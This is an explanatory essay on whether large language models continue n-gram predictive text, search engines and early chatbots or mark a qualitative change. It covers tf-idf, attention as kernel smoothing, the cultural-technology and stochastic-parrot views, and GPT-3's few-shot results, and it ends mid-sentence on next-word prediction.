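# Are large language models continuous with search engines, autocomplete and chatbots, or a qualitative change?

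## How predictive text, search engines, chatbots and language models work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, and it produces new text by choosing one piece after another. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, made LLMs familiar to the general public. LLMs now write software, answer questions, translate and hold conversations. Earlier programs did versions of many of these things. Phone keyboards suggested the next word, search engines found answers on the web, and a chatbot held a limited conversation in the 1960s.

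Researchers disagree about whether LLMs are a further stage of predictive text, search engines and early chatbots or something of a different kind. Much depends on how the older programs worked, and their methods were quite different. Predictive keyboards counted word sequences, search engines looked words up in an index, and the best-known early chatbot rearranged its user's sentences.

### Predictive text

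In the technical sense, a language model is any program that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. The idea is older than the computer. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1913 sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and calculated how likely a vowel was after the previous one or two letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied the method to English words in 1948. The term "language model" came later, from a speech recognition group at IBM. A speech recogniser must choose "I will be back soonish" over "I will be bassoon dish", and it can use word probabilities to do so.

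The simplest such program is the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the n−1 words before it. It does so by counting:

P(next word | context) = C(context followed by next word) / C(context)

Here C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. When n is 2, the model is a bigram model and the context is a single word. Jurafsky and Martin work through a training text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is 2/3. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so the probability that a sentence starts with "I" is also 2/3. The word "am" is followed once by "Sam" and once by the end of the sentence, so each outcome has probability 1/2.

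The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities along the chain. "I am" gets 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/9, although it is not one of the three training sentences, so even this toy model can produce a new sentence. "I like ham" gets a probability of zero because "like" never directly follows "I" in the training sentences.

Such zeros are the main weakness of counting. A longer context improves predictions, as Jurafsky and Martin show with models trained on 38 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training set (lower is better), fell from 962 with no context to 170 with one word of context and 109 with two. But the longer the context, the less likely it is to occur in the training text. Shakespeare used 29,066 different words, which allow about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, but his complete works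 contain only 884,647 words. A four-word model of Shakespeare has only six possible continuations after "It cannot be", including a full stop.

The usual remedy is backoff, in which the program drops the earliest word of a context that does not occur and tries again. Suppose a three-word model of the sentences about Sam has to continue "Sam like", a pair that never occurs in them. The program drops "Sam", finds "like" once, followed by "green", and offers "green". In one common version, "stupid backoff", each shortening multiplies the score by a fixed penalty, typically 0.4. Since "green" follows the only occurrence of "like", it scores 0.4 × 1. Backoff lets the model continue a context it has not seen, but the prediction ignores the dropped words. Researchers have since built n-gram models over trillions of tokens, but more text cannot remove the problem entirely, since people keep writing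 new sentences.

### Search engines

A search engine is a retrieval system that finds stored documents matching a query and ranks them. Scanning every document for every query would take far too long, so the engine builds an inverted index beforehand, which lists the documents that contain each word and how often the word occurs in each. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, illustrate this with four short documents: (1) "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?", (2) "Sweet sorrow", (3) "How sweet is love?" and (4) "Nurse!". Their index looks like this.

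| Word | Documents, with number of occurrences |
|---|---|
| sweet | 1 (twice), 2 (once), 3 (once) |
| love | 1 (once), 3 (once) |
| nurse | 1 (once), 4 (once) |
| sorrow | 2 (once) |
| how | 3 (once) |
| is | 3 (once) |

For the query "sweet love" the engine reads the top two rows, never looks at document 4, and then has to rank the other three. The classic method, tf-idf, weights each word in a document by multiplying its term frequency by its inverse document frequency. Term frequency is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the number of times the word occurs in the document, so it rises slowly with repetition. Inverse document frequency is the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of documents over the number that contain the word, so a rare word counts for more. "Sweet" occurs in three of the four documents and has an inverse document frequency of 0.125, while "love" occurs in two and has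 one of 0.301.

The query and each document thus become lists of weights, one per word. The engine scores a document by the cosine of the angle between its list and the query's, which is high when the weight falls on the same words. Document 1 scores 0.747. Document 2 scores 0.078 because it lacks "love" and most of its weight lies on "sorrow". By the same calculation, document 3 scores about 0.36, because some of its weight lies on "how" and "is". BM25, a widely used refinement, adds a correction for document length and a setting for how much repetition counts. Web search engines also use other evidence, such as the links between pages.

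A search engine returns text that somebody wrote and doesn't compose any of its own. The user has to read that text and work out the answer.

### Chatbots and question-answering systems

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who would normally repeat a patient's words as a question. Each of its rules has a keyword, a pattern that splits up the user's sentence, and a template for the reply. Suppose the user types "It seems that you hate me". The program finds the keyword "you" and matches the sentence to a pattern consisting of any words, "you", any more words, and "me". It then puts the words between "you" and "me", in this case "hate", into the template and prints "What makes you think I hate you?" If the user had typed the nonsense word "zibble" instead of "hate", the program would have printed "What makes you think I zibble you?" When no keyword matches,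 it prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

People became deeply involved with ELIZA even though it produced its replies from a list of text substitutions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, recount that some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. The episode is a reason to be cautious about judging a program by the impression its conversation makes.

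IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was far more complex. One clue asked for the author whose most famous novel was inspired by William Wilkinson's account of Wallachia and Moldavia (Bram Stoker, who wrote *Dracula*). Watson first analysed the clue's wording to identify the type of answer needed, in this case an author. It then searched a stored library of reference works and other texts and extracted many candidate answers from the results. For each candidate, it gathered further passages and applied many separate tests, such as whether the candidate was the right type of thing, whether dates and places fitted, and how closely a passage matched the clue. Finally, it combined each candidate's scores into a single confidence score and ranked the candidates. On ordinary clues, Watson pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in the top answer was high enough.

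Douglas (2023), in *Large Language Models*, places Watson in the symbolic tradition of artificial intelligence, whose designers study a task and then write their understanding of it into the program. This description fits most of Watson's pipeline, although IBM's engineers used machine learning on past quiz questions to set the weights of its tests. Watson was built to answer clues like the Stoker one and ELIZA to play a therapist, and neither could have done the other's job.

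### Large language models

An LLM descends more directly from the n-gram model than from any search engine or chatbot. LLMs and n-gram models both estimate the probability of what comes next in a text, but they calculate it differently.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explain the usual procedure, byte-pair encoding, with the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives "dcddc". Now "dc" is the most frequent pair, and replacing it with e gives "ede". The string has gone from eight symbols to three, but the alphabet is larger. When run on a large body of English, the procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

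Each token then becomes a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors. This is the main difference from n-gram models, which rely on counting and treat "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols. In *A History of Large Language Models*, Gregory Gundersen gives the example of a sentence about a cat walking on the sidewalk. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are close together, training on that sentence also raises the probability of the same sentence about a dog. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues first applied this idea to language modelling in 2003. Gundersen finds no conceptual difference between training their model and training today's largest ones, since both learn by predicting the next word.

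A word's meaning also depends on its neighbours, sometimes distant ones. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken; change "tired" to "wide" and it means the road. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, use this pair of sentences to introduce attention, the central operation of the transformer, which is the neural network design behind most LLMs. Attention computes a new vector for each position in the text as a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. In simplified form:

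aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢᵢxᵢ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the share it contributes to the new vector at position i. The shares add up to 1. The network sets them by comparing the vector at position i with each of the others and giving larger shares to those that resemble it most. A full transformer first multiplies every vector by learned matrices, so training determines what counts as a resemblance and what information is passed along. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) that this is a form of kernel smoothing, a technique from 1964. In the sentence about the chicken, the largest shares for "it" come from "chicken" and "road", because at that point "it" could still refer to either.

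A transformer computes many such averages in parallel, passes the results through a small network, and repeats the operation in each of 12 to 96 or more layers. From the final vector it calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. The loop ends when the model produces an end-of-response token. An n-gram model can generate text with the same loop, and Shannon sampled sentences this way in 1948.

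The parameters get their values in pretraining. The training program runs through text from the web, books and other sources, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Good predictions require a great deal besides grammar. Completing "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes a fact about Virginia Woolf. After training, the model works from its parameters alone and cannot consult the training text, whereas a search engine keeps its documents.

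Pretraining produces a program that continues text but does not yet do what its user asks. When researchers told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote a similar request about gravity instead of an explanation. Developers correct this in post-training. They train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses labeled with the one that people or another model preferred. In a later stage, they reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as math problems. All these stages adjust the same parameters that pretraining set.

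A trained model can also pick up a task from its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a user supplies a few worked examples, the model will often handle the next case in the same way, although its parameters do not change and the effect ends with the conversation. Jurafsky and Martin regard prompting, which they date to 2019, as a turning point in the history of language processing. Before then, the normal way to solve a problem was to collect labelled examples and train a separate classifier for it.

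An LLM can answer "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" without looking anything up, because "Charles" and then "Darwin" are the probable continuations. The same procedure can produce fluent but false answers, so many products now connect the model to a search engine and place the retrieved passages in its prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who types a question into a search page today may be using both an inverted index and an LLM.

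### A neural language model inside autocomplete

Predictive text had moved from counting to neural networks before ChatGPT appeared. One example is Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence as a Gmail user types. In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe its neural language model, which they developed on about 8 billion English messages. The model uses the subject line, the previous email, the date and the time of day, and Gmail shows a suggestion only when the model gives it a high enough probability. They report that the system was saving users more than a billion characters of typing a week.

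Chen and colleagues also tested transformers. At about 80 million parameters, a transformer predicted emails better than an LSTM, the leading neural design before transformers, which processes text one token at a time. But the transformer took roughly twice as long per suggestion, and the product had to respond within 60 milliseconds 90% of the time, so they chose the LSTM.

They also kept the n-gram model. For each user the system builds a small one, with backoff, from that person's sent mail, and averages its probabilities with those of the large network:

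P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

Accuracy peaked at α = 0.4. On a test account, the network alone completed "Will this work for sm" with "all group?", while the blend completed it with "artcompose?" So in 2019, a neural language model and a counting method that goes back to Markov both contributed to the same suggestion. Their outputs could be combined because both were probabilities for the next word.

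### What "continuous" and "qualitative change" can mean

Smart Compose makes it easy to call LLMs a continuation of autocomplete. That description and its opposite can each refer to at least four things: whether engineers arrived at LLMs by modifying older software, whether LLMs can do things no earlier program could, whether their internal workings are different, and whether the change was sudden. Two programs can give the same answer when one looks it up and the other calculates it, so neither design history nor performance reveals what a trained network computes. A very large difference can also build up in small steps, so the size of a change doesn't show whether it was sudden.

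Whether LLMs are continuous with earlier language models can depend on whether we compare their descent or their abilities. An LLM has a fixed maximum context length and ignores any text before that. Shalizi observes that this makes it a finite-order Markov model, in the same mathematical family as the n-gram model, so the continuity in descent is clear. But people had been experimenting with Markov models of language for decades, and Shalizi knows of nobody who got results anywhere close to those of current LLMs, which suggests a large change in abilities. This comparison does not show how a trained network arrives at its probabilities, or whether the improvement was gradual or sudden.

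## The view that language models continue older information technology

Shalizi's remark about Markov models belongs to a larger argument he makes with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the cognitive scientist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell et al., 2025), they class LLMs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. None of these shares a design with an LLM, but the four argue that LLMs likewise let people draw on information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to treat the models as intelligent agents, or as early versions of them.

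### Writing, markets and bureaucracies

Cultural technologies, such as writing, print, libraries and internet search, change how people pass on what others have learned. Farrell and colleagues call markets, bureaucracies and elections social technologies, which coordinate large numbers of people by condensing what they know. One of their examples, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the market price. A manufacturer can respond to a copper shortage without knowing its cause, because the price has gone up. Such summaries leave things out. The price of petrol, for example, may not include the damage from carbon emissions. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables, paid little attention to the housing market and missed the instability building up there.

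On this account, an LLM both gives people access to what others have written, as a library does, and condenses a body of text too large for anyone to survey. Farrell and colleagues argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers during post-training.

Gopnik adds an account of what such a technology lacks, which Farrell explains in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), drawing on her earlier work with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. Children learn about the world by acting on it and seeing what happens, whereas an LLM learns from text written by people who have already done so. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik therefore expect LLMs to be better at passing on discoveries than at making them, and argue that children are better than the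 models at finding new causal relationships.

In May 2026 two of the four authors restated the argument in terms from complexity science. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe an LLM as a coarse-graining of its training text, meaning a representation that keeps the main features of something complicated and discards the rest. Among macaques, for example, weaker animals signal submission to stronger ones, and the signals add up to a rough record of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. The grain grades of nineteenth-century Chicago, another coarse-graining, let merchants buy grain without inspecting it, but the owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with bad until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them.

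Farrell and Shalizi want people to ask the same questions about an LLM that the farmers asked about the grades: what the summary has lost, and who gains from the loss. They expect the loss to be greatest for unusual cases, because a model trained to do well on average gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones.

These authors see language models as continuous with older technology, but they think the effects could perhaps rival those of print. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell places AI in a transformation that began with the Industrial Revolution and has since included electricity and the computer.

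### The library catalogue

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi calls LLMs a new form of information retrieval. Card catalogues also brought readers into contact with other people's minds. He thinks the worry that LLMs will grow into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as nightmares about catalogues going feral.

The comparison rests on what a prompt does. "Prompting is conditioning," Shalizi writes. A prompt restricts the model's probability distribution to texts that begin in a certain way. The user receives a sample from

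P(continuation | prompt)

If the prompt is "Dear hiring manager", a language model assigns most of the probability to continuations that resemble application letters. Prompting a model to be an agent likewise produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi denies that this makes the model an agent.

Shalizi also borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, the stock of symbols, habits and forms that intelligent people have left behind. One example of intellect is the alphabet, which anyone can learn but very few could have invented. Shalizi thinks that large models have learned nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes in that stock. If the models make people smarter, he expects it will be by giving them access to stored intellect.

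A card catalogue, though, has a card for every book and produces no new text. Shalizi allows for this in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, where he says only that prompting is "something like" searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling from what comes after them. An LLM can reproduce some passages exactly, but it has no room for all of its training text. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while its 15 trillion training tokens come to about 60,000 gigabytes at roughly four characters each.

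Post-training further weakens the comparison. Shalizi describes a model fitted to reproduce the distribution of its training text. Pretraining does this, but he notes that training on human ratings aims at a different distribution. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems can move the model even further from its training text, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on how often people have written similar ones. Farrell and colleagues treat human ratings as another way the models depend on people. This argument is weaker when a program checks the answers, although people still choose the problems and write the program.

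### Stochastic parrots and the blurry JPEG

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) also present LLM output as reworked text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by the probabilities of their combinations and without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but training text contains only the forms, so a model trained on it has no access to the meanings.

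In a set of slides, Bender (2026) returns to a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020. A highly intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages. They argue that the octopus learns only patterns in the signals, however intelligent it is.

In the parrot paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues also held that Karen Spärck Jones's conclusions about earlier language models, mainly n-gram models, still applied to models such as GPT-3. Spärck Jones, a computer scientist, had argued that anyone who uses language models has three options, none of them attractive. They can treat every task as recovering a message from a noisy signal, which rarely makes sense outside speech recognition. They can give up on theoretical insight and regard the models as a convenience. Or they can assume a statistical relationship between inputs, outputs and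 meanings that researchers know to be false.

For evidence they pointed to tests of language understanding on which Google's BERT and similar models had scored well. Other researchers had shown that the models relied on accidental cues in the test questions, by removing those cues. That finding concerns the models of the time, whereas the argument from form covers any model trained only on text, however well it performs. Many current models are also trained on images, so the argument's premise no longer fits every model.

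The parrot argument is about meaning, whereas the catalogue argument is about use, and people don't fault a library catalogue for understanding nothing. Underwood finds the cultural technology view the more positive of the two. In his account, calling a model a parrot implies that it fakes intelligence with a huge repertoire of templates, while a cultural technology transmits patterns of behaviour, as libraries and the printing press do. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrot paper, both published updates in 2026.

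The other comparison comes from a February 2023 *New Yorker* essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is an image format that saves space by discarding detail. As Willison (2023) summarises the essay, ChatGPT compresses a vast amount of information, losing much of the detail, and fills the gaps with grammatical guesses. On this view, ChatGPT gives false answers when it guesses wrong.

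Farrell and colleagues borrow Chiang's image of a blurred copy, but it leads to a different judgement than the comparison with a library catalogue. Chiang compares the output with an original, and a blurred copy is simply a worse version of it, whereas a catalogue is useful because it does something that the books cannot.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow replied to Chiang within days with *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), which suggests treating everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, much as removing water from orange juice makes concentrate. Generating text adds new randomness, like mixing the concentrate with different water, and produces a version of the original. This fits how LLMs sample text better than Chiang's JPEG analogy does, since the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

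### Attention as kernel smoothing

Shalizi supports the continuity view with mathematics as well as metaphor. He argues, for example, that attention matches kernel smoothing, a method from 1964.

Suppose a statistician knows the value of some quantity at several points and wants to estimate it at a new one. E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey S. Watson independently proposed averaging all the known values, with more weight on the points most similar to the new one. If the known points are x₁ to xₙ and their values are y₁ to yₙ, the estimate at a new point x₀ is

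estimate at x₀ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

Here K is the kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. If three weather stations report 10, 14 and 20 degrees, and the kernel values for their closeness to a village are 3, 2 and 1, the estimate for the village is (3 × 10 + 2 × 14 + 1 × 20) / 6, or 13 degrees.

Attention uses the same formula with different names for the parts. When the network updates its vector for "it" in the sentence about the chicken that didn't cross the road, the parts correspond as follows.

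| Kernel smoothing | Attention | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| New point, x₀ | Query | The vector for "it" |
| Known points, xᵢ | Keys | The vectors for "it" and every earlier word, including "chicken" and "road" |
| Known values, yᵢ | Values | The information that each of those words contributes |
| Kernel, K | Exponential of a scaled dot product | The score that makes the shares of "chicken" and "road" large |

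The kernel in a transformer is

K(u, v) = exp(W₁u · W₂v / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and W₁ and W₂ are the learned matrices. Nadaraya and Watson had no such matrices, and used kernels that depend only on the difference between two points. Each of a layer's parallel smoothers has its own matrices, and engineers call it an attention head.

Shalizi made the connection in March 2023. He had read the original transformer paper carefully several times and could follow the mathematics, but he couldn't see what attention was for. He later found that Tsai and colleagues had published the result in 2019. They had also put it to practical use, improving the attention in language models of the time with standard tools from the kernel literature.

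Kernel smoothing describes only part of a transformer, however. A transformer also contains small neural networks, and its later layers average over vectors that earlier layers have computed. A classical smoother keeps its data and averages over them, whereas attention averages only over the text in the prompt and the reply so far. Knowing that attention is kernel smoothing is therefore not enough to know what the whole network has learned to calculate.

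Shalizi makes this argument without belittling the models. In the same notes, he writes that a large and able group of researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like the feats of modern LLMs. He finds it humbling that a key step turned out to be something statisticians had been doing for decades, and wonders what else statisticians are missing about tools they think they understand.

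### The Markov argument and its limits

Shalizi is right to class LLMs as finite-order Markov models, because their output depends only on the text within a fixed-length context. If such a model keeps generating text and dropping the oldest tokens, its output should therefore eventually settle into a fixed distribution that does not depend on the prompt.

There are also simple patterns that no finite-order Markov model can capture exactly. Shalizi's example is the "even process", which generates 0s and 1s from coin tosses. Heads produces a single 0 and tails produces a pair of 1s, so the 1s always come in blocks of even length, as in 0110, and the string 010 never occurs. A program can predict the process as well as possible by storing only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A Markov model uses only the symbols in its context, and when those are all 1s, they don't determine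 whether that number is odd or even.

Shalizi expects a larger model with a longer context to approximate the process more closely by adding special rules for ever longer strings, but never to reach the simple rule. He says he has no idea what this implies in practice. For the even process itself the effect is tiny, because a context of 1,000 symbols almost always contains a 0 to count from. Only about one in 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ such contexts consists entirely of 1s.

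What the classification leaves out is how the model arrives at its probabilities. The most direct way to build a Markov model is a table with one row for each possible context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the number of rows would be

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store such a table. Nobody could fill it either, because the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 contain at most 1.5 × 10¹³ different contexts of that length, and almost any long prompt a user types will be missing from them. An LLM therefore has to calculate probabilities for contexts that were not in its training data, and it can do so in any way and still be a Markov model.

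A program that reads an addition problem and writes out the correct sum one digit at a time can be a finite-order Markov model. It is one if the problem and answer fit within 1,000 tokens and the program looks no further back, in which case it gives each correct digit a probability of 1. The same label therefore covers both a program that does arithmetic and Markov's own calculation of how often vowels follow consonants in *Eugene Onegin*.

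Shalizi accepts much of this. He writes that the neural network handles unfamiliar contexts through "some sort of complicated implicit smoothing across contexts", and he presumes that researchers arrived at this scheme by repeatedly trying to beat the best benchmark results. The earlier Markov models that performed so much worse than LLMs had their own techniques, such as varying the length of the context and pooling similar contexts. He would like to see how the old methods perform with an LLM's resources, starting with the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. Until someone explains how the network's smoothing works, the Markov argument shows that LLMs belong to an old mathematical family but not why they are so much better than its other members.

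### Which claims can be tested

People who hold this view grant that LLMs bring something new. Farrell and colleagues say the models allow new operations on culture, such as turning a simple argument into flowery metaphors or condensing ornate prose into plain language. Library catalogues, search engines and Wikipedia do not do this. Shalizi calls LLMs a new form of cultural technology because most people have little experience with devices that sample from such complicated distributions. Farrell and Shalizi find it astonishing that people can now manipulate representations of entire bodies of human culture by typing ordinary sentences.

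The classification of language models as a cultural technology would be hard to refute by experiment, because a program that lets people draw on what others have written is a cultural technology whether or not it can also reason. But its proponents also make several claims that could turn out to be false.

Proponents of this view expect LLMs to be least accurate where training examples are scarce, which researchers can check by comparing accuracy on common and rare versions of the same task. Researchers can also test the claim about causal discovery by giving children and models the same unfamiliar device and seeing who works out what makes it go. The results apply only to the models tested, and newer ones may do better.

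Farrell and colleagues also write that LLMs have no conception of truth and falsity, and Shalizi says that a model does the same thing when it "hallucinates" as when it gets things right. If so, researchers should find nothing in a model's internal activity that distinguishes the two cases.

Their forecast that more data and computing power will not turn LLMs into agents is harder to judge. They describe an intelligent agent as something that acts on a changing world, builds and revises models of it, and sets itself new goals. In March 2025, they considered all AI systems very far from this. LLMs connected to other software now work on a computer for long stretches and adjust to the results, which meets part of the description but doesn't show that they set their own goals. Developers have added tools and new kinds of training as well as more data and computing power, so these systems don't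 directly test the forecast.

The most important of these claims is that LLMs, in Shalizi's words, "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems, or anything of that sort". He attributes any appearance that they are to "embers of autoregression". The phrase comes from a 2023 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who found that models were worse at tasks such as decoding a simple cipher when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. This is evidence that next-token training affects performance, but a system could show the same bias and still reason some of the time.

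Neither of Shalizi's technical arguments settles the matter. The addition program follows a procedure even though it is a finite-order Markov model, and kernel smoothing is only one step in a much longer calculation. He is more cautious in his notes on transformers, where he calls predicting the next symbol "a very powerful goal". A program that gets the next symbol's probabilities right and can update its state after each symbol also gets the probabilities right for any distance ahead. The smallest program able to do this would reveal a good deal about the process that produced the text. Shalizi considers it a fascinating and important question whether LLMs contain anything like such a program.

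He recommends investigating it with a method that Keyon Vafa and colleagues published in 2024. They use a setting whose true structure they know, such as a street map. Two routes that end at the same corner leave a traveller with the same options, so a model that has learned the map should treat them as equivalent. It should also distinguish routes that end at different corners.

Planning can be tested in a similar way. In a modest sense, a model plans if it chooses a later word before writing the words that lead up to it, and researchers studying models' internal workings have reported cases of this. One demanding test of reasoning is whether a model can solve a problem whose solution nobody has written down. Shalizi observed in 2025 that markets and scientific disciplines accomplish things no individual mind could. He had no idea what the equivalent feats of large models might be, if there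 were any, and added, "Maybe we'll find out." LLMs have since written proofs that settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

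## The view that language models are a qualitative change

People who see a qualitative change point to the range of things one LLM can do. Neither ELIZA nor Watson could have done the other's job, but an LLM can attempt both, and its user only has to describe each one in ordinary language. They also reject the idea that a program trained to predict the next word can only be a kind of autocomplete.

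Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes both arguments in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). In 2015 his team began building the next-word models for Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. He writes that most AI researchers, himself included, did not expect a better next-word predictor to reason or use common sense, because they thought those abilities would need something extra in the code. Many late nights of conversation with LaMDA, a large language model that Google built in 2021, changed his view. An impressive conversation proves little, as ELIZA's users showed, but by then researchers at OpenAI had measured a similar model's range of abilities.

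### One program for many tasks

Most machine learning systems of the 2010s did one task, such as recognising faces or sorting product reviews into positive and negative. By 2019 engineers could start from a single pretrained language model, but they still had to adjust its parameters for every new task, using thousands of labelled examples. A person usually needs only an instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task, as Brown, Mann and colleagues pointed out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

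"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many parameters (175 billion). After training the model, the researchers gave it each task as text, without changing its parameters. "Zero-shot" prompts contained only an instruction, "one-shot" prompts added a worked example, and "few-shot" prompts usually had between 10 and 100 examples. To get a translation, for instance, they could give the model several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then an English sentence on its own. The natural continuation is the French for that last sentence.

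These are some of GPT-3's scores, as percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |

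GPT-3 could rarely do the first two puzzles from an instruction alone, and Brown and colleagues thought its training text was unlikely to contain them, so they concluded that the model seemed to learn these tasks from the prompt. GPT-3 never solved reversed words. Its tokens are often whole words or large parts of words, which makes tasks involving single letters difficult.

GPT-3's best score on TriviaQA was higher than the 68.0% scored by a system trained for the task and able to search 21 million documents. On another set of questions, that system scored 44.5% and GPT-3 scored 29.9%.

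The researchers also tested GPT-3 on invented words. After giving it a few examples with other nonsense words, they told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it and asked for a sentence using the word. It wrote a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The phrasing is clumsy, but the model had produced a past tense for a verb the researchers had made up.

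To measure the effect of size, they trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Across 42 benchmarks, the larger versions scored higher on average and also gained more from the examples in the prompt. Scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, but accuracy on arithmetic jumped. The version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80.2%. Size did not help with every task, and even the full model did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

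In October 2020 researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) report in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more text. One pointed out that GPT-3 could do so many things, from summarising articles to writing code, that it was hard to work out everything people might use it for.

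GPT-3 gives some support to both views. OpenAI got its abilities by enlarging a design the company already had, which is a clear case of continuity of descent. But GPT-3 could also do tasks its developers had not prepared it for, which is what proponents of a qualitative change mean by generality.

### What predicting the next word can require

Agüera y Arcas writes that researchers used to call text prediction "AI complete", meaning that nobody could do it properly without first solving general intelligence. They therefore expected the results to stay mediocre forever. He now thinks they were right that doing it properly requires general intelligence, but wrong to conclude that the results would never improve beyond mediocre.

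Agüera y Arcas argues that next-word prediction contains every task a person can do at a keyboard, since almost any exam question can become an unfinished sentence with several possible endings. One of his examples begins "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is". The mountain is 5,895 metres high and an American penny is 1.52 millimetres thick, so the answer is about 3.9 million. Unless a program has the answer stored, it has to get both facts and the division right to continue the sentence correctly. An n-gram model would probably use only the last words, "Kilimanjaro is", and ignore the pennies.

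Other tasks that look narrow also require knowledge of the world. Agüera y Arcas gives the example of a program translating a sentence into Spanish. In the sentence, someone dropped a bowling ball on a violin and had to get "it" repaired. The Spanish for "repair it" is *repararlo* if "it" is the violin and *repararla* if it is the ball. Both are grammatical, so choosing correctly depends on knowing which object is likely to break.

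Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example to Spencer Greenberg in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective is about to name the culprit, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argues that a program that predicts this word well must have understood something significant about the novel.

Training does reward such a prediction. For each token, pretraining penalises the model by

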